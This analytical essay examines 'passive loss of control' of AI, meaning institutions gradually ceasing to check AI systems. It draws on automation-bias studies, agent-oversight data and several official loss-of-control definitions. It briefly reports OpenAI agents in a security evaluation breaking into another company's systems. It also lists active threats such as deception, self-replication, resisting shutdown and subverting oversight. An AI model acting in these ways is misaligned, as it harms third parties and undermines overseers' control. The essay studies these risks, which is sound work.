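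In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems. This was a serious failure of control, but not a loss of control as the reports define it. All three editions based their reassurance on the limited capability of AI systems. That reassurance weakens as models improve, and it never applied much to passive loss of control, which does not depend on capable systems. Better models may even add to that risk, because it is harder to justify paying someone to look for mistakes when people find fewer of them.

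## How strong is the evidence for passive loss of control?

The 2025 Report supports its account of passive loss of control partly with research on automation bias, citing two reviews. One, by Kate Goddard and two colleagues, appeared in a medical informatics journal in 2012. The other, *We and It* by Chugunova and Sele (2022), covers 138 experiments on how people interact with machines. Both reviews mostly describe individuals working with one system on one task, and neither is about loss of control.

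### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. Chugunova and Sele (2020) describe both in a working-paper version of their review. In one example of omission errors, experienced air traffic controllers were less likely to notice a conflict between aircraft when an automated system had failed to flag it than when they handled conflicts manually. In another, professionals who read mammograms missed cancers their software had not marked. Pilots made commission errors when they followed faulty automated checklists, which misled them more easily than paper ones did. Good writers using a spellchecker made both kinds of error, overlooking mistakes it had missed and changing words they had spelled correctly.

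Such errors can harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result. Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for a computer's wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). Researchers can count such reversals only if the clinician reaches a decision before seeing the advice, so that figure would leave out people who have stopped forming their own view.

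Omission errors are probably more worrying for passive loss of control, because they are harder to discover. Someone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a benefit may appeal, but if the system approves a fraudulent claim without raising a warning, nobody has a reason to review the decision.

Still, these studies show people overseeing a system badly rather than not overseeing it. The controllers and mammogram readers were still doing their job of looking for problems. The 2025 Report's trust route applies only where people have no duty to check, so experiments in which people are asked to check don't test it, because the request gives them that duty.

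The 2025 Report's paragraph on passive loss of control omits one of the main conclusions of Chugunova and Sele's *We and It*, that people seem willing to rely on automated support, even too much, but dislike giving up their authority over a decision entirely. In one series of experiments, people could let an algorithm forecast how well business graduates would do. The algorithm's forecasts were consistently better, yet many people who had seen it make mistakes preferred their own. Managers at a clothing retailer also tended to reject a system's advice on when to mark down prices.

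This reluctance would slow a formal handover of decisions to AI, but it may do less to prevent an informal one. People were more willing to use a forecasting algorithm when they could adjust its answers, even slightly. An official who keeps final approval might therefore be comfortable relying on a system that she would never allow to decide alone. However, Chugunova and Sele say that relatively few studies support the idea that people are more willing to use algorithms when they retain authority.

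### The newer studies

The 2026 Report cites more recent research in its section on human autonomy. The largest of the four studies below is the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from a study of Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera.

| Study | Design and size | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
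| Checking AI suggestions | Randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers | People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right answer, and those who liked AI missed more errors | No group worked without suggestions |
| Unaided colonoscopy | Before-and-after comparison of 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists | Doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% | No random assignment, so something else may have changed |
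| AI use and critical thinking | Survey of 666 people | Heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking | Self-ratings, and a correlation that does not show what caused what |
| Writing with a chatbot | Experiment; the 2026 Report does not give its size | Both the text and the writers' own opinions moved towards the chatbot's | Measured influence on opinions, not whether people check a system's work |

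In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, they judged whether a figure given "according to the AI" was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors. Some participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures overall than the others and let more wrong ones through.

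The 2026 Report describes this result correctly but omits that participants with the extra task also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, accuracy no longer differed between the groups. The extra task made people more accepting of the AI's suggestions without making their work worse. Because every participant received AI suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions themselves made people less accurate.

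Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, and sceptics caught more errors. But Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 1,230 participants, fewer than half. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them spot mistakes.

The results by type of error may matter more for passive loss of control. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules to recognise. They were online workers without specialist knowledge, so the gap probably reflects what they knew more than how much they trusted the AI. An agency that replaces its experts with cheaper reviewers could face the same problem even if the new staff are careful and suspicious.

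The 2026 Report understates the colonoscopy result. It says clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI "had dropped by 6%" three months after AI support was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, which is 6.0 percentage points, or a relative fall of about 21%. These rates are the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, so they do not measure how many adenomas doctors missed.

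Budzyń and colleagues' study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a change in the patients or the season may have made a difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI.

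By contrast, a Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it and finally without it again. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after, and the adjusted analysis again found no clear change. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

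The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial was also too small to rule out a real decline. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, close to the Polish result.

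### What people check when AI agents act

None of these studies shows how people supervise AI agents in ordinary use. The most useful data from 2026 come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, for which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions, many of them with its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

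Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The first trend looks like the 2025 Report's trust route only when taken alone. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

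That interpretation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

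Anthropic also studied companies that build their own agents on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones, and 73% overall. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes mislabeled actions as having human involvement, so the true figures may be lower. But some companies may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

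In a separate engineering post, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless we know how many requests deserved a refusal. If 7% did, a perfect reviewer would accept 93%, and so would someone who refused 7% at random.

Constant requests for approval still wear people down. The software developer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not make them behave safely, and that an automatic mode that can block an agent's actions is a better solution. He may well be right about safety. But Hendrycks and colleagues, in their passage on enfeeblement, expected people to respond to trouble with AI by using more AI, and the automatic mode is an example of this.

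Anthropic sells Claude Code and argues against rules that would make people approve every action, so it has an interest in how readers interpret these figures. The data also end in early 2026 and come from one company. They are strongest for programming, where people can test the result by running the code. Checking an agent's legal or medical work often takes as much expertise as doing the work, so users in those fields may oversee agents differently.

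### When people rely less, and when they should rely more

Automation bias is stronger in some conditions than in others. According to Chugunova and Sele, highlighting a person's responsibility for the outcome and training people to shift their attention between tasks both seem to reduce it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes similar results from flight simulators. Participants showed less bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. Those who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system also did better. Crews were as prone to the bias as individuals.

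These results suggest that lapses of oversight are not inevitable. They also support part of the 2025 Report's argument, because if responsibility makes people check more carefully, removing a duty to check should make them check less. The protection that accountability offers against passive loss of control therefore depends on whether a country's institutions keep people accountable.

Money worked less well in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues promised some participants a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy put them in the top tenth, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best.

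Changing the interface can also help, though sometimes with drawbacks. One option is selective prediction, in which a system withholds its advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of medical professionals, found that this limited the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which someone misses a condition that is present. Participants might have taken the absence of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error.

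The 2026 Report lists further options, such as interfaces that make people think slowly and "reliance drills", in which organisations monitor whether staff rely too much on AI. It also says that early experience of a system strongly shapes how people use it later. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they showed participants either three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start. Both groups treated the remaining suggestions similarly. Three suggestions may be too few to form a habit, but the result is a reason to be cautious about remedies that depend on a good first impression.

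Some of the bias may come from how researchers study it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did realistic work from their own field, the bias was much weaker or absent. But experts can still show it, as the pilots and air traffic controllers did. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

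Relying on a system is also often reasonable. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI, up from 31.9% without it. If a system is more accurate than its reviewer, extra checking can make decisions worse. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 25 of its 50 errors but wrongly overturns 30 of its correct decisions. The final result has 55 errors, five more than without the review.

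This is a good argument against treating all reliance as bias, but a weaker one against passive loss of control. The agency in the example could sensibly stop reviewing cases, but it would then be less likely to notice if new legislation or a different group of claimants made the system much less accurate. Automation bias is by definition a mistake, whereas people could lose control passively through a series of decisions that were each sensible at the time.

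### From individuals to whole societies

The inference from automation bias to passive loss of control has four steps, and the evidence gets thinner at each one.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What the studies above do not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals rely on AI too much | Errors in many experiments, unaided detection by doctors, approval settings for agents | Changes in the same people over many years |
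| Institutions rely on it too much | Performance in a few clinics, human involvement in one company's agents | Whether an institution's own checks still catch errors |
| Many institutions do so at once | Which industries use agents | How well institutions across an economy oversee them |
| People cannot reverse the process | The skills of 13 doctors after AI was gone | Whether an institution can still work without AI |

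An institution can be more reliable than its staff because it can have a second person check the work, hire auditors and investigate complaints. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But if both see the same AI suggestion, they may miss the same errors, and in the worst case 20% get through. Beck and colleagues cite research that found people make more systematic errors when they correct a machine's suggestions than when they work unaided. They also warn that agreement between reviewers may then make the work look better than it is. Along with the finding about flight crews, this suggests that adding reviewers may help less than managers expect.

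An institution can become too reliant on AI even if none of its staff is biased. Managers may dismiss human reviewers to save money, even when they know the reviewers catch serious mistakes. The 2025 Report also describes loss of control through opacity, which does not require automation bias either, because even a sceptical official cannot check decisions that come too fast to read. Evidence about individual bias can therefore neither establish nor refute passive loss of control. Research on budgets, staffing and contracts may tell us more about how institutions become too reliant on AI than another experiment on attention.

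The remedies face a similar difficulty in institutions. The 2026 Report points out that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so making them do tasks without it goes against their incentives and gives up some of the benefit. It adds that pressure to deploy AI quickly can leave organisations and governments little time to evaluate its effects. An agency would have to hold its staff responsible for decades, much longer than the hour an experiment might last.

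The third step requires many institutions to rely too much on AI at the same time. In Anthropic's data, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. At least among this one company's customers in early 2026, heavy use of agents had not yet spread evenly across the economy. Usage data would not show whether oversight had lapsed, because two hospitals could use the same system equally often and check it very differently.

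The 2026 Report calls society-wide effects "highly speculative" and says that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them. No data therefore shows that a society-wide loss of oversight has begun, but this is not reassuring, because researchers would not yet know how to recognise such a loss.

The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing whether people could reverse the process, and its result is mildly encouraging. The doctors used AI for a time, then stopped and worked about as well as before. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day might never learn to work well without it.

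In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is also reassuring, but it concerns whether individual actions can be undone. An organisation might be able to undo almost everything its agents had done and still be unable to manage without them.

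## Did later official definitions keep the passive form?

The 2026 Report kept the term "passive loss of control" but moved it to a footnote. Most of the laws, codes and proposals that have defined loss of control since January 2025 either omit the passive form or cover it only if read broadly. The clearest exception is a research agenda published in Singapore in July 2026.

### The footnote and the new definition

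The 2026 Report's section on loss of control covers only active scenarios. A footnote of about 50 words distinguishes these from passive scenarios, in which "the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control" through over-reliance on AI. According to the footnote, the section on human autonomy partly discusses similar scenarios. The 2025 Report covered the passive form in a paragraph of about 120 words and a branch of a diagram.

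The footnote is in some respects clearer than the 2025 paragraph. "Broad adoption" shows that the concern is about many institutions at once, not a single agency. The footnote also covers reliance on AI for important functions other than decisions, which could include running a power grid. But it doesn't explain how oversight lapses. "Over-reliance" also implies that people are making a mistake, although a society could also come to depend on AI through individually reasonable choices.

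The glossary's definition of control also changed. The 2025 Report defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it. The 2026 glossary drops oversight from the definition and describes control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Under the old definition, an agency that could no longer follow its system's decisions had lost part of its control, even if it could still switch the system off. The new definition supports that conclusion only if influencing a system in a desired way requires knowing what it is doing.

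The definition of *loss* of control, by contrast, became easier for the passive form to meet. The 2025 Report required that there be no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 section requires that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible", although the glossary keeps the older wording. The new wording fits dependence well. In the invented benefits office, after the last experienced officers had retired, the minister could still switch the system off and train new staff. That is a clear path to regaining control, but it could be extremely costly if every agency in the country had to take it at once.

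The rest of the 2026 section rules this case out anyway. Bengio and colleagues list three factors that would all have to be present for a loss of control: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. A benefits system that does exactly what officials ask lacks that propensity, no matter how much they depend on it.

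The deployment environment brings back some of the social causes in the 2025 paragraph, since organisations may be under pressure to save money on safeguards such as limited permissions. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers must decide whether to have rules on the access and permissions AI systems get in different environments. Such rules would restrict how much people delegate even to well-behaved systems, so they could reduce passive loss of control, though the section recommends no policy and does not discuss that effect.

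### From institutions to individuals

The new section on human autonomy is about an individual's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. Bengio and colleagues divide this ability into authenticity (having values that are really one's own), agency (being free and able to act on one's choices) and the competence that supports both. Much of the section concerns AI companions, mental health and emotional dependence on chatbots. It cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

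The 2025 paragraph was about companies and governments that delegate decisions. The 2026 Report discusses the elements of that paragraph separately. It covers excessive trust under human autonomy, as automation bias in individuals, and competitive pressure in the passage on deployment and the chapter on risk management. The closest match for opaque decisions is a passage on why researchers cannot reliably explain what models produce, but it is mainly about the difficulty of designing safety tests and oversight measures, not about whether a ministry can still follow its own decisions.

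An institution's dependence on AI can therefore go unmentioned. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide claims, and now employs only people who never learned to decide one by hand. They may think critically, choose their own goals and have no attachment to any chatbot, so their personal autonomy is intact. The system is not misaligned either. But the office cannot do its job without it, and neither the section on autonomy nor the one on loss of control deals with that situation directly.

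The glossary term "collective autonomy" could have connected the two sections. The glossary defines it as a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, with meaningful options for influencing its circumstances. An agency that could no longer work without its software would have fewer such options. The section on human autonomy does not use the term, and comes closest to the subject in its passage on evidence gaps, which mentions that weaker decision-making skills might reduce institutional accountability.

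The drafters knew about the literature on slow failures. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, was in the 2026 writing group, as was Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The edition's narrower scope is a likelier reason for the change than ignorance of that work. Bengio and colleagues limited the edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. Passive loss of control fits this scope badly because people can stop checking a system that is far from the frontier.

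Between the two full editions, the project published two shorter Key Updates, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. Neither topic gave much reason to discuss passive loss of control, in which institutions stop checking their software.

### Would a society that had stopped checking count?

The easiest way to compare other definitions is to ask whether they would cover a society that had stopped checking its AI systems, even though none of the systems had resisted being checked. For some definitions, the answer depends on whether people could start checking again.

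The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, six months after the 2025 Report separated active from passive loss of control. It is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Bengio was one of the chairs for its safety chapter.

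Barrett and colleagues quote the Code's definition, which covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". People who have stopped checking a model may still be able to do all three, though one could argue that they can no longer direct it reliably if they have also forgotten how the work should be done. But the Code also lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. Every item on the list is about models or their behaviour rather than people's reliance on them.

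The Code could also cover the passive form as a further systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four specified risks, including loss of control. They should also look for other systemic risks, including threats to people's health or fundamental rights. A company could list society's growing dependence on its model among these. However, the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies only to providers of the most significant general-purpose models, so it places no duty on a ministry that uses one.

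California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, treats loss of control as a kind of incident. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a "critical safety incident" includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". If a society stopped checking its AI systems, that would not meet this definition until someone was injured or killed. Even then, if the harm came from a neglected AI system wrongly cutting off a sick person's benefits, investigators might struggle to show that anyone had lost control of the model, or when.

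The law's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in ETO AGORA's collection of AI legislation, describe loss of control as a catastrophic risk that advanced AI capabilities could pose. This description also fits active loss of control better than passive, since the passive form needs no particular capability.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in keeping the passive form. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed a meeting organised by Singapore in May 2026. It defines loss of control much as the 2025 Report did, but adds scenarios of "passively ceding control". It also says that loss of control could come about through gradual, systemic changes in which AI systems acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence (citing Kulveit and colleagues), and describes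 research on how people can keep meaningful control over institutions as valuable.

The Consensus gives the passive form much less attention when it sets priorities. It limits itself to technical research, and its summary for policymakers lists about half a dozen priorities under loss of control. These include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable. None of these priorities involves examining whether a ministry, court or bank can still oversee its AI.

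One priority does concern a kind of passive loss of control within AI companies. These companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, and the Consensus warns that their staff may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. This resembles the 2025 Report's account of passive loss of control through opacity, with an AI developer in place of the benefits agency.

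The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also excludes slow failure in a footnote, which puts "human disempowerment" out of scope because of its uncertain nature. The playbook derives its three grades of loss of control from 12 scenarios in the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. The exclusion is understandable, since nobody has a good estimate of what it would cost for people to lose influence over their institutions, but it means the grades rest mostly on scenarios whose economic impact was easier to estimate.

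The *Playbook* does have a name for a society that has delegated too much. It is in a "state of vulnerability" when highly advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control if something triggered it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A society that had stopped checking might well be in this state, but for Stix and colleagues it would not have lost control until the trigger came. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, this account requires a final trigger, so it leaves out passive loss of control in which nothing ever goes dramatically wrong.

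Stix and colleagues also quote two American definitions. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists things an AI system might do, such as breaking its operators' rules, pursuing other goals or subverting oversight. The research organisation RAND instead focuses on oversight, describing situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. RAND's wording can cover both active and passive loss of control, because oversight can fail when a machine defeats it or when people neglect it.

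| Text | Operative words | Would a society that had stopped checking count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Report | Systems operate "outside of anyone's control", and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" | Not in the main section; a footnote names it as a separate form |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not while they could still do so; arguably later |
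| California's SB 53 | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Not before someone was hurt, and unclear after that |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Includes "passively ceding control" | Yes, if there were no clear path back |
| Apollo's *Playbook* | Severe harm that is hard to interrupt; "human disempowerment" is out of scope | No, though it could be in a "state of vulnerability" |
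| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A system "subverts oversight" or otherwise misbehaves | No, unless a system also misbehaved |
| RAND | "Human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an AI | Probably, if the results were serious |

Bengio had a leading role in three of these texts, and each treats the passive form differently. This is weak evidence about his own opinion, because all three were collective work, but it suggests that a document's purpose affects its definition more than who leads it. The Code tells companies what to assess and the Consensus tells researchers what to study, and a neglected topic is much easier to add to a research agenda than to a list of duties.

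### Two responses to the confusion

By late 2025, researchers were complaining that "loss of control" meant too many things. Stix and colleagues looked for a settled meaning in other industries and found none. In car safety, it can mean that a vehicle turns away from the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity, that someone gains unauthorised access to personal data. They worried that a vague term would lead to false alarms and make the real threat look speculative.

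Barrett and colleagues responded with a method for finding out how control fails, which can be used without first settling on one definition. They borrowed it from safety engineering, where analysts treat an organisation and its machines as a control system:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a loop, in which a controller acts on a process and sensors report the results.
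3. Identify actions by the controller that would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those actions, or stop safe ones from having an effect.

In this approach, control is lost once a system operates outside its safety limits, even if nobody is hostile and every part is working as intended. Applied to the benefits office, the method would treat the officer as the controller and the files she reads as her sensor. When she has too little time for each file, the sensor misses most errors, and her estimate of the system's accuracy goes out of date. An analyst would find the same failure in feedback whether the AI had hidden its errors or the officer had stopped looking for them.

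This makes the method better suited to passive loss of control than most of the definitions above, at least for a single organisation, but it doesn't yet cover a whole society. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a simple kind of control system and have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, with controllers that are part human and part AI, or with no single controller. The last gap is the most important, because in slow failure the drift happens across many organisations that nobody directs as a whole.

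Chin and colleagues changed the definition, tying control to people's ability to achieve their goals. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. Similarly, a state could have perfect command of its AI systems and still be unable to do what it wanted with them. Conversely, people might stay in control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system, provided they could notice when their goals were not being met and do something about it.

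They add that any claim about control should specify who has it and at what level. A team can lose control of its paperwork while the ministry above it remains in control of its budget. They examine three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. The 2026 Report's autonomy section deals mainly with individuals, and its loss-of-control section deals with threats that could reach humanity as a whole. The benefits agency falls under coordinated groups, as did most of the 2025 paragraph on passive loss of control.

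Their account also explains how a group can lose control without changing internally. To stay in control, a group needs enough capacity to deal with the obstacles it faces, which they call requisite variety. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence could lose control even if no judge ever used AI. The invented officer with too many drafts to check has a similar problem.

### What a narrow definition is good for

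The best argument for a narrow definition is that companies and regulators can act on it. A company can test before release whether its model copies itself to other computers, resists being shut down or behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the result is bad, a regulator knows which company to contact. Chin and colleagues cite a proposal for seven indicators of loss of control, including scheming, deception and drift in a model's behaviour, all of which concern the AI system itself.

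It is much harder to hold a developer responsible for the passive form. Under the EU Code, companies must keep assessing and reducing risks until the risks are acceptable. But a company that sells a model to hundreds of public agencies cannot make them train their staff or read their own files, and it usually cannot see whether they do. If the law held the company responsible for every agency's dependence on the model, the only sure way to comply might be to stop selling to them.

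These are good reasons for a narrow definition in a law aimed at developers, but they don't apply when the developer itself has stopped overseeing its AI systems. If an AI company hands its safety evaluations to AI systems that its staff no longer understand, the loss of oversight is passive, but a regulator could still inspect the company's records and hold it responsible. The EU and Californian definitions could mention this case without making developers responsible for other organisations' loss of oversight.

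For other organisations, the duty would have to fall on those that use AI. Some rules of this kind already exist, such as the EU AI Act's separate provisions on human oversight of high-risk uses, which include decisions about public benefits. But such rules apply to one system and one organisation at a time. A hundred agencies could each comply, with a trained officer and a working off switch, and still be unable to cope if they all had to switch off their AI systems in the same month. None of the definitions in the table makes anyone responsible for monitoring that risk.

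The case for a narrow definition is weakest in the 2026 Report, which places no duties on companies and recommends no policies, so it could describe a risk without identifying anyone responsible for it. The Report could have kept "loss of control" for active scenarios and covered institutional dependence in a separate section, as it did for individuals. The UN panel, which has a broader scope, could still take up the subject. Bengio and colleagues mention human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy in connection with the panel, but not passive loss of control, although it overlaps with accountability.

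## What did the consensus format do to slow-failure ideas?

The reports may contain little about slow failure because researchers knew little about it, or because of how a large group had to write them. Climate science is a useful comparison because the UK government said in February 2024 that good practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the project's guiding principles.

### From draft to report

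The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report:

1. The Chair decides the scope, chooses the writing group and appoints senior advisers.
2. The writers synthesise existing research, using only high-quality sources, though some of these may lack peer review.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits.
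4. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides.
5. The panel receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The word "consensus" slightly overstates the agreement this format requires. The Chair has the final decision on content, including wording, and no panel member can veto a sentence. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* explains that at the IPCC, by contrast, governments and scientists agree on each summary for policymakers line by line. If a claim about slow failure disappeared from the AI reports because a panel member objected to it, Bengio, as Chair, must at least have let the objection stand.

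Only panel members have the right to a printed dissent. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser who had co-written a taxonomy that includes the Production Web, could argue for a stronger passage, but he could not add a dissenting footnote if he lost. Ciarán Seoighe, the only panel member who used the right, raised other concerns.

In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio explains that the project intentionally excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. Reviewers of the 2025 Report, however, included 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for that edition, states that industry had no influence over the content, but also that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. Both statements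 can be true only if "influence" means the power to insist on a change.

There is no sign in the published texts that companies got passive loss of control removed, even though a company that sells AI to hospitals and ministries has an interest in how an official report describes those customers' dependence on AI. The term first appeared in the edition that companies reviewed.

### Space and the existing literature

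A synthesis tends to give more space to topics with more published research. The 2025 Report comes close to saying so when it turns from passive to active loss of control on the grounds that researchers discuss the active form more often. It gives about 120 words to passive loss of control and about 160 to intentional loss of control, which it also describes as little studied.

The amount of research seems to have counted for more than the strength of the evidence. The 2025 Report has about 350 words on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In the main example, a system rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game learned to go to where the coin usually was. The Report found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. There were many more experiments on automation bias, but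 they were about individuals, and few researchers had connected them with a loss of control across society.

The rule on sources might also have worked against slow-failure ideas. The 2025 Report lists six signs of a high-quality source, including a clear description of methods, a frank account of limitations and influence in the scientific community. Christiano's *What failure looks like* was influential, but it is an essay built on stories and has no method in the usual sense. The rule was not very strict, however, since the paragraph on passive loss of control cites Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers.

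Alternatively, there may have been too little research to fill more than a paragraph. This is hard to separate from the effect of the format, because a synthesis gives little space to topics with little research. But the lack of research didn't make such brief coverage inevitable. In 2023, when even less had been published, the British discussion paper, which didn't have to represent the literature in proportion, gave the handover of decisions its own heading and about twice the space.

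Lack of space is a weaker explanation, at least for the full edition, because the section on loss of control more than doubled in length while the part on delegation hardly grew.

### An argument that crosses chapters

Much of the slow-failure argument is about how one part of society affects another, which makes it hard to place in a report with a separate section for each risk. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the economy, culture and the state might fail to keep one another in check:

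- The links between them can spread harm as easily as they prevent it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its economic power to influence both government policy and public attitudes.
- A remedy in one area can shift the burden to another. If a state regulates AI-generated culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over how they understand the world.
- The same incentives to replace people with AI apply in all three areas at once, so none of them is a safe base from which to correct the others.

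Dividing the work among specialists made it easier to miss the connections between sections. A labour economist could review the section on jobs, or a specialist in market concentration the section on that subject, find every sentence accurate and have no reason to ask how it connected to the rest. The reports did have places for these connections, in the Interim Report's chapter on cross-cutting risk factors and the 2025 Report's chapter on general challenges. The 2025 executive summary even lists together the possibilities that users won't know what their AI agents are doing, that agents will operate outside anyone's control and that interactions between AI systems will create complex new risks.

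Kulveit and colleagues also divided their paper by subject, with separate sections on the economy, culture and states, but they added a section on how the three interact. A report with separate chapters can make the slow-failure argument if one chapter connects the others. The outline of the AI reports was a decision about scope, which the rules left to the Chair, and reaching a consensus did not require that outline.

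The writers' expertise is another possible explanation. Most came from AI research and AI policy, and might not have thought of tax revenue or the loyalty of police officers as part of loss of control. The senior advisers were more varied, and in 2025 included the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared a Nobel prize for research on institutions, the political scientist Helen Margetts, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The contributor lists give names and affiliations but not who worked on which section, so it is unclear whether any of the three commented on passive loss of control.

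### Claims that not everyone would accept

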